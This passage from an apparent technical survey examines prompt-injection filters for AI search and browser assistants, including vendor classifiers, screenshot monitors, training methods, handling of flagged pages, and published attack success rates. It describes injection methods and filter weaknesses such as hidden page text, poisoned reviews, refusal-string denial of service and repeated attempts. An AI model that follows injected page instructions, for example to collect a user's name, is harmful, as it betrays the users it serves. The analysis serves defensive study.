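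The difference between the averages points from ordinary text towards instructions. Multiplying by Σᵢ⁻¹ gives less weight to features that vary between instructions, such as the choice of verb, and more to features that instructions share. The score of a text is how far its activations lie along w. AEGIS sets the threshold using only harmless text, so that only a chosen fraction of that text scores above it.

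The detector repeats this at several layers and takes a majority vote. Suppose each of seven layers wrongly flags 10% of harmless texts, and the detector flags a text when at least four layers do. If the layers' mistakes were independent, it would flag only about 0.3% of harmless texts. But each layer works on the output of the one before, so the mistakes aren't fully independent, and the paper acknowledges that this makes its theoretical bound on false alarms optimistic. The paper gives the measured false alarm rate as 0.29% in the text but 2.9% in the main results table. The accuracy figures in that table fit 2.9%.

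AEGIS added about 120 milliseconds of delay in tests on a small model, compared with under 10 for the smallest classifiers and more than 1,000 for a general model used as a judge. Those tests used short texts from tasks such as grammar correction and spam detection, so they don't show how it would perform on web pages.

Both detectors need access to the main model's activations. The company that runs the model has this access, but a developer who rents it through an online service usually doesn't. Each new main model also needs its own detector, although fitting AEGIS took only a few hundred examples.

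Neither detector is designed to tell whether an instruction is harmful. The note to AI readers in the software documentation that Saxton found is probably helpful, but it might well set off either detector. Abdelnabi and colleagues would count that as a correct result, because they regard it as a breach whenever a model follows an instruction in retrieved data. A company that wants its assistant to read such documentation might disagree. In 2025 Microsoft still listed TaskTracker under research, separately from Prompt Shields and its other working defences.

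### A monitor for the screen

Some assistants work from screenshots of a page instead of its text. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early example, a research preview that controlled a browser with a virtual mouse and keyboard. A separate monitor checked the screen for suspected injections and could pause the task. OpenAI set the monitor to catch as many attacks as possible, even if that meant some false alarms. It flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.3%.

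After OpenAI's testers found new attacks in one session, the company raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% within a day. This is good evidence that the monitor was easy to update, but weaker evidence that it would catch the next unfamiliar attack, because OpenAI was responding to attacks it had just seen. The company doesn't say what kind of model it used, how it trained the model or how long each check took.

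The *BrowseSafe++* team also built a screenshot detector and explains its construction in more detail. The software makes a small thumbnail of the whole page and cuts the full-size image into overlapping strips 1,536 pixels high. The detector scores the thumbnail and every strip, and the page's result is the highest of these scores, as with pieces of text. A typical page takes about 0.18 seconds.

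A screenshot filter can catch instructions inside an image, which BrowseSafe doesn't attempt, but it misses text that the browser never displays. That hardly matters if the main model also works from screenshots, since it doesn't receive the hidden text either. It would be a serious gap for a search assistant that reads extracted text, because most of the injected text that Khodayari and colleagues found was hidden this way.

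### What the companies disclose

Microsoft launched the document part of Prompt Shields as a preview in March 2024. Zarfati (2024), in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*, explains why the company's existing jailbreak detector was not enough. Someone who attacks an assistant through the chat box often uses recognisable language about rules and previous instructions, but an injected instruction can be an ordinary request, such as finding important emails and forwarding them. That request is harmless when the user types it and an attack when it appears in a stranger's email, so the classifier has to treat the same words differently depending on where they came from.

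Prompt Shields checks user prompts and documents separately. The document check looks for the kinds of attack that users type and for commands related to fraud, malware, data theft, and hiding or promoting particular information. Microsoft says this check covers documents, emails and web pages. The service reports, as true or false, whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the content. A developer who gets too many false alarms can exempt trusted sources or have the service record detections without blocking, but the documentation describes no score or adjustable threshold for these attacks.

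Microsoft has said that it trained the Prompt Shields classifier on known attack techniques in several languages and updates it continually. One 2024 edition of the documentation promised good results only in English. Another edition listed eight languages, including Chinese, German and Spanish, and warned that quality might vary in others, which a search assistant can easily encounter in the pages it retrieves.

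Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that detect malicious instructions in emails, files and other formats when a user asks Gemini about material in Workspace, Google's set of office programs. Google was still introducing the classifiers when it published the account. It built them from a catalogue of AI weaknesses that it collected with help from outside researchers, whom it pays for reports. Google doesn't say in the account whether the same classifiers check web pages that Gemini finds through search.

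Anthropic claims the broadest coverage. It says that it scans all untrusted content entering the model's context, and that its classifiers detect commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons or other page elements. It was describing Claude's browser extension, which can click and fill in forms as well as read. Anthropic reports how often attacks succeeded with and without its safeguards, but doesn't publish the false alarm rate or explain how the classifiers are built.

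| Filter | Material the company describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Prompt Shields | Documents, emails and web pages | Type of model, training data, threshold, error rates |
| Google's classifiers for Gemini | Emails and files in Workspace | Type of model, threshold, error rates, any use on web pages |
| Anthropic's classifiers for Claude | All untrusted content during browser use, including images | Type of model, training data, threshold, false alarm rate |
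| Perplexity's BrowseSafe | Web pages as HTML, in an AI browser | Whether its live product uses the published model and threshold |
| OpenAI's Operator monitor | Screens during browser use | Type of model, training data, threshold, delay |

None of these accounts is specifically about web search in a chat assistant. Prompt Shields is a component for other companies' products, Google writes about office documents, and Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI write about software that operates a browser. The same methods could work on search results, and the companies may well use them there, but they don't confirm it in these publications.

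### Training on harmless look-alikes

Zhang and colleagues built 14,719 pages to train and test BrowseSafe, using about three quarters for training. The training data is public. They took text from real websites, removed personal details and put it in realistic HTML. They then added instructions to some of the pages, either in hidden parts of the code or by having a language model rewrite a visible passage to include them.

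Models trained only on simple attacks and ordinary pages memorised words common in attacks and did badly on realistic attacks. Ordinary websites contain many things that resemble an injection, such as hidden form fields, labels for screen readers and blunt commands to the visitor. The researchers therefore added harmless examples of these features to both the clean and the injected pages, so that a model could no longer get the right answer just by detecting hidden text.

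For the newer detector, the *BrowseSafe++* team went further and gave every injected page a clean twin, identical except for the injection. The training rewards correct answers on each page and adds a penalty when the twins' scores are too close together:

penalty = softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Here x⁺ is the injected page, x⁻ is its twin, and m is the score gap the researchers want, set at 0.5 for text. Softplus is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and grows steadily for positive ones. If the injected page scores 1.2 and its twin 1.0, the gap of 0.2 is too small, so training adjusts the model to widen it. Because the two pages share a topic, layout and writing style, only the injected text can explain the difference in scores.

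Most of the injections came from live websites that Perplexity's browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, which makes them more realistic than invented ones. But the researchers collected only pages that the agent's existing classifier or its fixed patterns had flagged, and kept those that three large language models mostly agreed were injected. An attack that both the classifier and the patterns missed could not enter this part of the collection. The new detector may therefore miss some of the same attacks as the old one, even if it is much better at detecting those in the collection.

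Training data also becomes outdated as attacks change. The *BrowseSafe++* team had seen 481 combinations of attack type, position on the page and attacker's goal by the end of 2025, and 614 by late September 2026.

### Google's training cycle

Google responds to changing attacks by continually retraining. Gavish describes this process for Workspace, using Gmail and Docs as examples. To find new attacks, Google employs people to attack its products, runs software that generates and refines attacks, pays outside researchers for reports, and follows public disclosures in places such as blogs and social media.

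Staff then reproduce each attack, check whether they already know about it, and record it in a central catalogue by technique and likely harm. Each entry goes to a team responsible for dealing with it. A single report gives a classifier very little to learn from, so Google uses a system called Simula to generate synthetic variants. Gavish says the new workflow increased synthetic data production by 75%, but doesn't give the starting point.

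Google retrains the classifiers on some of the variants and tests them on the rest. It uses the same data to improve the prompts of its language-model judges and to train Gemini to ignore injected instructions. Fixed rules can cover an urgent threat in the meantime. Finally, Google measures how much difference a defence makes by simulating attacks on Workspace features with it switched on and then off.

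The value of the held-out set depends on how Google splits the data. If variants of one reported attack end up in both sets, a good score shows that the classifier recognises new versions of a known attack, but is much weaker evidence that it would recognise a new kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues tested BrowseSafe with three kinds of split, using the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1. BrowseSafe scored 0.905 with an ordinary split. The score fell to 0.863 when they removed whole types of attack from the training data and tested on those, and to 0.788 when they did the same with whole categories of position on the page, such as particular hidden fields or rewritten paragraphs.

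Gavish doesn't say whether Google separates its sets by attack or only by example, how long a cycle takes, or what harmless emails and documents the classifiers learn from. Gavish also doesn't give the results of the tests with each defence on and off.

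## What the assistant does when a page is flagged

When a page scores above the threshold, the software around the filter determines what happens to the page and the answer. Companies have described five kinds of response, and some products combine several.

Suppose a resident asks what the council charges to collect garden waste. The assistant fetches five pages: the council's own page, a newspaper article, a parish newsletter, a private waste company's site and a residents' forum. Someone has posted a comment there instructing AI readers to find out the user's name, and the page filter flags the forum.

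| Response | What the main model works from | What the resident sees |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the whole answer | Nothing that reaches the resident | A notice in place of an answer |
| Remove the flagged source | Four pages | A normal answer, perhaps with a notice |
| Warn the main model and continue | Five pages and a warning | A normal answer, perhaps with a remark about the forum |
| Pause and ask | Nothing more until the resident decides | A warning and a choice |
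| Record the flag only | Five pages | A normal answer |

### Google's three outcomes

Google's 2025 account of Gemini's defences gives the clearest published rule for choosing between these responses. If the classifiers find malicious instructions in all the material a request depends on, Gemini blocks the response. If they find them in only some of it, Gemini leaves out the unsafe content and answers from the rest. If they find none, the response goes ahead, although a later safety step can still block it. Under this rule, the resident would get an answer based on the four unflagged pages, and would get no answer only if the filter had flagged all five. Google's examples are emails and files, so applying the rule to web search is an assumption.

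Google also tells the user when a defence is triggered. In its example, someone asks Gemini to summarise a file that contains suspicious content. A yellow banner appears with a notice that Gemini's response has been removed and a "Learn more" link to a help article. Google says it does this so that users can watch for similar attacks.

The rule looks less strict in Google's public help page *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*. The page describes a warning notice and the same choice between using none of the content and using part of it. But in its example, a user asks for a summary of several emails, one of which is malicious, and Gemini may not respond at all, although under the published rule it should summarise the others.

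### Telling the main model

When an assistant works in several steps, removing a flagged page can leave the main model without a result it requested. The model may then treat the fetch as failed and continue with its original plan. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues replace the flagged result with a placeholder that explains what happened, so that the model can change course and inform the user.

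The placeholder leaves out the details of the attack. A model that tried to explain to the user why the page was dangerous might follow the page's hidden instructions. An attacker could also use the explanation to improve the next attempt.

Anthropic describes a different approach for Claude's browser extension. When its classifiers detect an attack, they "adjust Claude's behavior" through what Anthropic calls an intervention. Anthropic doesn't publish the intervention's content or say whether the flagged text stays in the context. If it does, the model can still use the harmless parts of the page, such as other residents' comments about missed collections. But if the intervention is a written warning, it appears in the same sequence as the injected instruction, and the protection depends on the model giving the warning more weight.

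Anthropic improved its classifiers and its intervention over the same period and measured their effect together, so its results can't show how much of the benefit came from catching more attacks and how much from handling them better.

### Pausing, or only keeping a record

When the monitor flagged a screen, OpenAI's Operator paused the task, showed a warning and left the decision to the user. In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a newer main model but kept the same monitor, which it described as the primary layer of defence against injection (OpenAI, 2025).

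A pause stops the assistant before it does any harm, and a false alarm delays the user only briefly, but these delays add up over a long task. OpenAI's monitor flagged about one in 300 harmless screens, so a task with 50 screens would have about a 15% chance of at least one needless pause, if the mistakes were independent. The user may also have little information for deciding whether to continue, especially if the suspicious text is hard to spot.

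Anthropic uses a milder version for developers whose products let Claude operate a computer. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* says that extra classifiers check screenshots and, when they detect a possible injection, steer Claude to ask the user to confirm before it acts. Developers can opt out, which makes sense for a product that runs with nobody there to answer. Asking also seems better suited to an assistant that is about to send an email than to one that is only reading about garden waste.

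The least visible response is to record the flag and continue, which Microsoft offers developers as "annotate" mode. The user sees a normal answer unless the developer has programmed another response. Annotate mode gives no protection by itself, but it lets developers measure how often the filter would interrupt real users before they turn on blocking.

A silent flag can also influence later checks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when the system lets through a page that scored close to the threshold, the filter should report that the result was uncertain to any model that checks the assistant's next actions, which could then be stricter than usual. They expect this to help but haven't measured it.

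### Hold the page, or scan it while the model works

The software can hold each page until the scan ends, or give it to the main model immediately and interrupt the model if the filter flags the page. Anthropic advises developers to hold the page. The developer's software runs the tool, sends the raw result to a small, fast screening model, and passes it to Claude only if the screening model detects no injection attempt.

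Like Perplexity's design, the agent in Google's Chrome browser scans in parallel. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a classifier that checks every page the agent sees while the planning model chooses the next action. If the classifier finds content intended to misdirect the agent, it prevents actions based on that content.

The difference in delay is easy to calculate. If the scan takes s seconds and the main model needs m seconds for its next step, the total time is

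hold the page: s + m

scan in parallel: max(s, m)

Suppose the model needs 3 seconds per step and the scan takes 0.8 seconds. A step takes 3.8 seconds if the assistant holds the page until the scan finishes, or 3 seconds if the scan runs while the model works. Over a task with 100 such steps, holding the page would add 80 seconds. If the scan uses a slow general model that takes 25 seconds, a step takes 28 seconds with holding and 25 seconds in parallel, so running the scan in parallel hardly helps.

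Holding the page until the scan finishes is safer because the main model never reads a flagged page. If the scan runs while the model reads, the model may already plan to follow an injected instruction by the time the filter flags the page. That plan does no harm if the software waits for the scan result before carrying it out. The software must also wait before opening another page, since a web address can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

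A search assistant's next step is often the answer itself. If it starts streaming the answer before the scan ends, users can see text that the scan might have stopped, as with the asynchronous filters that Microsoft and Amazon offer for replies. A company could avoid this by scanning in parallel but not displaying any of the answer until the scan finishes, although this would lose some of the time saved.

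If a page is flagged after the main model has read it, the software also has to remove the page's influence from the context. Removing one piece of text may not be enough, as with Bing Chat's deleted replies, because any plan the model has already based on the page would still be there.

Not every company says whether its assistant reads a page before the scan finishes. Anthropic tells users of its browser extension that it flags possible injections "before they can affect behavior". This implies that the scan finishes before Claude acts, but Claude may already have read the page.

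### Refusing to read a whole site

A company can also block a source regardless of what its pages contain. After the 2023 demonstrations by Greshake and colleagues, Microsoft stopped Bing Chat from reading sites on GitHub Pages, a free hosting service. Such a block needs no classifier and adds almost no delay. But it also shuts out every harmless site on the service, including much software documentation, and an attacker can move to another host.

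Chrome's design instead limits the agent to sites relevant to the task. A separate component, which never receives the text of web pages, selects those sites. An advertisement embedded from an unrelated site would never reach the model. Parker explains that the first version kept only one list, of sites where the agent could both read and act. Such a list suits an agent filling a shopping basket better than a search assistant, whose purpose is to find pages that nobody chose in advance.

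Search engines can act even earlier by making an injected page harder to find. In mid-2024, Microsoft added a rule on prompt injection to its guidelines for website operators. As quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024), the rule forbids content that attempts prompt injection on the language models Bing uses, and sites that break it may be demoted or removed from search results.

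Microsoft kept the rule when it rewrote the guidelines in February 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, it expanded a brief mention into a full section called "Prompt Injection and AI Manipulation", which also covers Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026) quotes the new introduction, under which a site that breaks any of the guidelines may become less visible in Bing, disappear from its index, or become less eligible for "grounding", which means serving as a source for AI answers. The last penalty matters most for search assistants, since a page could be dropped from AI answers while still appearing in ordinary results.

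Google's closest equivalent is its broader set of spam policies, which now cover attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. Google warns that offending sites may rank lower or not appear at all. PPC Land (2026) dates this clarification to 15 May 2026 and says it applies existing rules to AI answers. A page with instructions meant to slant those answers would seem to break the policies even if nobody called it prompt injection.

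Google also bans text that a site hides solely to manipulate search engines, but it allows text meant only for screen readers and sections that open when a visitor clicks. To enforce this ban, a search engine must therefore distinguish manipulative text from some of the same kinds of harmless hidden text that make page filters hard to train.

These rules probably deter businesses that depend on search traffic more than attackers who can abandon one site and set up another. They also work only through the search engine that applies them, so a demotion in Bing makes no difference if the user pastes in a link or the assistant follows one from another page.

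### The cost of a lost page

Losing the forum would do the resident little harm, because the council's page has the price. But suppose the filter wrongly flags the council's page instead, just after the council has raised its charge from £48 to £52 a year. The other four pages still give the old price, so the assistant would report £48 and cite four sources that agree, with no sign that the most reliable page was missing.

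A notice helps the resident only if it identifies what is missing. Google's banner works for a single file because the user already knows which file it refers to. With five web pages, the resident wouldn't know from a general warning about suspicious content which page was missing. The assistant could name the site without quoting the instruction, so the resident could check the council's page directly. Naming the site would also confirm to an attacker that the filter had caught the page, though an attacker could often work that out from the page's absence.

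Outsiders might also trigger a filter on purpose. Many sites let strangers post reviews or comments, and Perplexity's design flags a whole page if any piece of it is flagged. A business could in theory plant an obvious injection in a review on a competitor's site so that assistants would leave the competitor out of their answers. This is a deduction from how the filters work, not a reported attack.

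The idea is plausible, because in a related incident a stranger's comment cut an agent off from a page it was meant to read. Anthropic had published a test phrase that made Claude stop with a refusal, so that developers could check how their products handled refusals. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes how someone put the phrase on the Wikipedia talk page of an agent built on Claude. Every time the agent's scheduled run fetched the page, its session ended. The post is the only account of the incident, and the phrase set off a built-in refusal rather than a filter for injected pages.

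Some site owners put the phrase on their own pages to keep Claude away. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, reports that Anthropic had fixed the behaviour by May 2026. Search Engine Journal describes tags that owners can use instead. One keeps a page's content out of Copilot's responses, and another limits Copilot to the page's address, title and a short extract.

A company could make planted text less effective by removing only the flagged piece of a page. On a shop's page, for example, this would remove a malicious review but keep the prices and opening hours. However, the filter may detect only part of the injection, and the main model would then still read the rest.

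## How many attacks the filters stop in published tests

A company can test a page filter separately from the assistant by running it on injected and harmless pages and counting its mistakes. It can also attack the whole assistant with the filter on and then off, and compare how often the attacks work. A good result in the first test doesn't guarantee one in the second. In one of Perplexity's experiments, a filter that flagged 95% of the original attacks cut a persistent attacker's success rate by only a tenth.

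### The filter alone: BrowseSafe-Bench

Zhang and colleagues built BrowseSafe-Bench, a collection of web pages, to train and test BrowseSafe. The test set has 3,680 pages, half of which contain an injection. To make the pages realistic, the researchers studied 100,000 anonymised tool results from a browser agent with millions of users. The pages imitate sites such as workplace tools, social networks and online shops, and there are eleven types of attack.

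The attacks are synthetic. According to Perplexity's public description of the data, *BrowseSafe-Bench*, the software that generated the pages also labeled them, marking a page as injected if it had put an injection there. This makes the labels reliable, but it also limits the test to attacks its builders thought of.

Zhang and colleagues don't list false alarm rates, but these follow from a figure they do publish, balanced accuracy. This is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless pages that pass, so

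false alarm rate = 1 + detection rate − 2 × balanced accuracy

For BrowseSafe, this gives 1 + 0.841 − 2 × 0.912, or about 1.7%. If the researchers tried a model at several settings, the table shows the result from the setting with the highest F1 score.

| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | 22.1% | under 1% | 0.360 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 66.4% | under 1% | 0.796 |
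| GPT-5 | 79.2% | 5.8% | 0.855 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.1% | 5.5% | 0.863 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.6% | 27.0% | 0.810 |
| BrowseSafe | 84.1% | 1.7% | 0.904 |

Haiku 4.5 caught slightly more attacks than BrowseSafe, but it also flagged more than a quarter of the harmless pages. The two small or specialised open models at the top of the table, from Meta and OpenAI, rarely flagged harmless pages but missed a third or more of the attacks. Sonnet 4.5 refused to classify 669 of the 3,680 pages at this setting, and the researchers counted each refusal as a flag, so some of its detections were refusals.

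### Detection rate or F1 score

The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* presents F1 scores as detection rates when it reports that BrowseSafe detects 91% of attacks, GPT-5 85% and Prompt Guard 2 35%. The figures for GPT-5 and Prompt Guard 2 match their F1 scores, and the article's chart labels BrowseSafe's result of just over 90% as an F1 score. BrowseSafe's exact figure is 90.4%, which Perplexity's notes for developers also call an F1 score.

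F1 combines the detection rate, R, with precision, P, which is the share of flagged pages that really are injected:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

BrowseSafe's precision was 0.978 and its detection rate 0.841, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.978 × 0.841 / 1.819 = 0.904. A filter whose flags are nearly always correct can have an F1 score well above its detection rate. Reading F1 as the detection rate therefore overstates Prompt Guard 2's performance the most. Its two versions caught 21% and 22% of the attacks, not 35%.

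BrowseSafe misses about 16% of attacks, or roughly 290 of the 1,835 injected test pages. The Decoder incorrectly puts the figure at nearly 10%.

### Other languages and visible text

The 76% detection rate that the same article gives for multilingual attacks is actually the average balanced accuracy of all the models tested, a measure on which guessing would score 50%. The average was 85% for attempts to extract the assistant's hidden instructions, the easiest type of attack to detect.

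BrowseSafe did better than average on both multilingual attacks and the easiest attacks, with balanced accuracies of 0.82 and 0.96. These scores and its false alarm rate imply that it caught about two thirds of the multilingual attacks and 94% of the easiest ones.

An injection's position on the page made a larger difference. Average balanced accuracy was 90.9% for instructions in HTML comments, which are notes in the page's code that a browser doesn't display. It was about 75% for instructions in visible paragraphs, which accounted for 1,028 of the injected pages, more than half. The average for visible footers was 69.1%, but the test included only 15 of those, so paragraphs are a better comparison. BrowseSafe itself caught almost every attack in a comment but only about 74% of those in paragraphs.

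The lower figure is probably more relevant to a search assistant. A text extractor that drops comments would remove the first group of attacks before the main model read the page, with or without a filter, but it would keep an instruction in a visible paragraph.

Harmless features that resemble an attack also made the models less accurate. Average balanced accuracy was about 90% on pages with no such features, fell to 81% on pages with three, and stayed close to that level on pages with up to twelve. The size of the drop is uncertain because only 44 test pages had none of these features, but nearly all real websites would have some.

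### Newer models as filters

General models have improved since that test. *BrowseSafe++*, by Chen and colleagues, tested sixteen models on 9,175 pairs of injected and clean pages. GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 score, at about 0.92. Its accuracy on HTML pages implies it caught about 97% of the attacks, but it also flagged 14% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% of the clean pages and caught roughly 80% of the attacks. The two tests used different attacks, which may explain part of the difference from GPT-5's 79% in the earlier test.

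As early as January 2025, OpenAI reported that Operator's monitor detected 99% of attacks with a 0.3% false alarm rate, though it had just updated the monitor to deal with newly found attacks. No detector in either of Perplexity's tests matched that result.

A model that recognises an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models the same pages twice, once to classify and once to read while carrying out a user's task. In 8,182 (74%) of the 11,035 cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page when asked to classify it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5.

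This is a good argument for a separate filter, even one built on the same model as the assistant. Asking a model whether a page contains an attack can bring out knowledge that the model doesn't use while working on a task. But the researchers counted a model as following an injection if it took any step in that direction, such as adopting a tone that only the injection asked for. They had also told the models to finish every task without stopping for confirmation, which probably made them follow injections more often.

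### Anthropic's test with safeguards on and off

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of Claude's browser extension as a whole system. An automated attacker tried and combined injection techniques that Anthropic already knew to be effective. It had 100 attempts in each test environment and could adapt as it went. Anthropic ran the attacker against four models in three conditions: the model alone, the model with the extension's original safeguards, and the model with the improved ones.

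The share of attacks that a set of safeguards removed is

1 − (success rate with safeguards / success rate without)

For Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards, that is 1 − 1.4/8.0, or about 83%.

| Model | Alone | Old safeguards | New safeguards | Removed by old | Removed by new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 22% | 86% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 22% | 86% |
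| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 8% | 80% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 5% | 83% |

The old safeguards did little, and for Opus 4.5 they may have done nothing. The gap for Opus 4.5 is 0.4 percentage points. Each percentage is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so chance alone typically moves the gap between two such rates by about 0.7 points. The new safeguards had a similar effect on all four models, and that effect is far too large to be chance.

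The 83% isn't a detection rate, because the safeguards include the intervention after a flag as well as the classifiers.

The 1.4% is also a share of attempts, not of environments. At 100 attempts each, it averages 1.4 successes per environment. The average doesn't show whether those successes are spread across many environments or concentrated in a few that are easy to attack. Anthropic itself says that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

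In a different test of the same model, attackers succeeded much more often when they could try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security company Gray Swan's benchmark, which uses very strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 33.6% of cases, and with 100 attempts, in 63%.

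If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the probability of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ

That gives a predicted rate of 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The first is fairly close to the measured rate, but the second is much too high. Evidently, nearly all attempts failed in some cases, while in others the attacker succeeded quickly. The average therefore understates the risk for anyone whose use of the assistant resembles the cases that were easy to attack.

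### When error rates multiply

Multiplying two error rates to estimate the safety of a filtered assistant can be misleading. If a filter misses 10% of injected pages and the main model, without a filter, follows the instructions on 10% of injected pages, multiplying gives an estimate of 1%, or one successful attack in 100.

This is correct only if the two failures are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to follow an injection the filter misses than one it catches. If the ten pages that the filter misses are exactly the ten that the model would obey, ten attacks succeed and the filter has achieved nothing. If the two groups don't overlap at all, none succeed. The general formula is

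attack success rate = P(filter misses) × P(model follows, given a miss)

and neither test of the separate parts provides the last term. A company has to measure it by running the filter and the model together.

Chen and colleagues did this with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on 1,024 tasks. Without a filter, the original injections succeeded on 4.00% of the tasks. The researchers then put their own detector in front of the model and replaced every flagged page with a notice. The detector blocked 94.53% of the injected pages, so if the failures were independent, the success rate should have fallen to

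4.00% × (1 − 0.9453) = 0.22%

or about two tasks. The measured rate was 1.37%, or 14 tasks.

Overlapping failures could explain the difference, but so could attacks that succeed even when the filter works, which the formula leaves out. If the attacker only wants to disrupt the user's task, blocking the page may do that. Over the full experiment, which allowed up to 64 attempts per task, 14 of the 862 successful attacks were on pages that the detector had blocked. The totals don't show how many of these 14 happened on the first attempt, so the amount of overlap is still unclear.

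The filter helped less as the attacker made more attempts. On the first attempt, it prevented about 66% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. After eight attempts, the success rate was 60% with the filter and 79% without it, a relative reduction of 24%. After 64 attempts, the rates were 84% and 94%, a relative reduction of 10%. The filter still slowed the attacker, raising the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from 98% to 91%.

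These results are worse for a search assistant than they first appear. The filter reduced the final success rate from 82% to 67% for attacks that tried to change something outside the conversation, such as a file or a message, but just from 98% to 91% for attacks that tried only to change the answer. The second comparison is closer to the situation of a plain search assistant, because an attacker can gain little from one except influence over its answers.

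### Filters designed for harmful chat

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can reuse an existing conversation filter to protect agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. Their benchmark combines 40 tasks, such as fixing a program or organising files, with 56 attacks placed in material that the agent comes across as it works. Across 19 models with no added defence, an average of 19.6% of the attacks succeeded, as judged by a language model.

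To compare defences, the researchers chose 20 attacks and up to ten of the tasks on which agents were most vulnerable, then tested five models, most of them small. Without a defence, 58.2% of these attacks succeeded. Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, two classifiers designed to detect harmful content in chats, each cut the rate by about a quarter, to 43.8% and 44.0%. Instructing the agent not to obey text it finds in its surroundings cut the rate by about three quarters, to 14.3%.

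The weak result for the two classifiers isn't surprising, since an injected command often contains nothing harmful in itself. Neither was trained specifically on injections, so the result shows much less about filters that were. It also depends on how the researchers formatted the material they gave the classifiers.

The written instruction also improved Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion under attack by 42 percentage points, but worsened that of Google's Gemma 3 12B by 17 points. Because the researchers chose tasks on which agents often failed, the reductions may not be as large elsewhere.

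### Direct and indirect attacks on newer models

AI companies publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, a cheaper one; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI added prompt injection results to the card in August.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect injections succeeded at average rates of 3.77% against Sol (about 75 times its direct rate), 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

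The gap probably overstates the effect of the route alone, since the direct and indirect tests used different attacks. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in other models. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to strengthen GPT-5.6, so the 0.05% measures resistance to an attacker the model had already trained against. One technique that worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 worked less than 10% of the time against Sol.

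Results are even better for known attacks. NeuralTrust, a company that sells security products for AI, reports that Sol and Terra had perfect scores on known injections delivered through connectors, which link the assistant to outside services, and that Luna scored 0.999. OpenAI's other indirect injection tests found a failure rate of about one attempt in 30, so the connector scores alone would give a developer too favorable a picture.

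Anthropic's recent results show even lower attack success rates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is an excellent result. It is good evidence that attacks like those in the test succeed less than about 2% or 3% of the time, but it doesn't show that they never succeed. If the true rate were 2.3%, a test of that size would still produce no successes about 5% of the time, because (1 − 0.023)¹²⁹ is roughly 0.05. Both companies have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.

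### Why the figures can't be ranked

Each rate counts something different, so ranking the models by these numbers doesn't establish which is safer. Opus 5 may be safer than GPT-5.6, and both may be far safer than the models in INFUSE, as the ranking suggests.

| Test | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's browser test, Opus 4.5 with new safeguards | Successful attempts, with up to 100 per environment | 1.4% |
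| Gray Swan's test, Opus 4.5 | Cases with at least one success in 100 attempts | 63% |
| OpenAI's indirect tests, GPT-5.6 Sol | Successful attempts, averaged over test environments | 3.77% |
| *BrowseSafe++*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with a filter | Tasks with at least one success in 64 attempts | 84% |
| INFUSE, 19 models with no added defence | Runs in which a judge found that the attack had succeeded | 19.6% |

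Published attack success rates depend on the attacker as well as the model. When OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on the same kind of indirect injection scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them and the humans in 13%.

The software around the model also affects whether an attack works. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in their simple test program and repeated them in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, keeping the model and the task the same. Only 102 (22%) worked again. Some of the others would probably have failed on a second try in the original program too, but the drop is large enough that the rate measured in one product is a poor guide to the rate in another.

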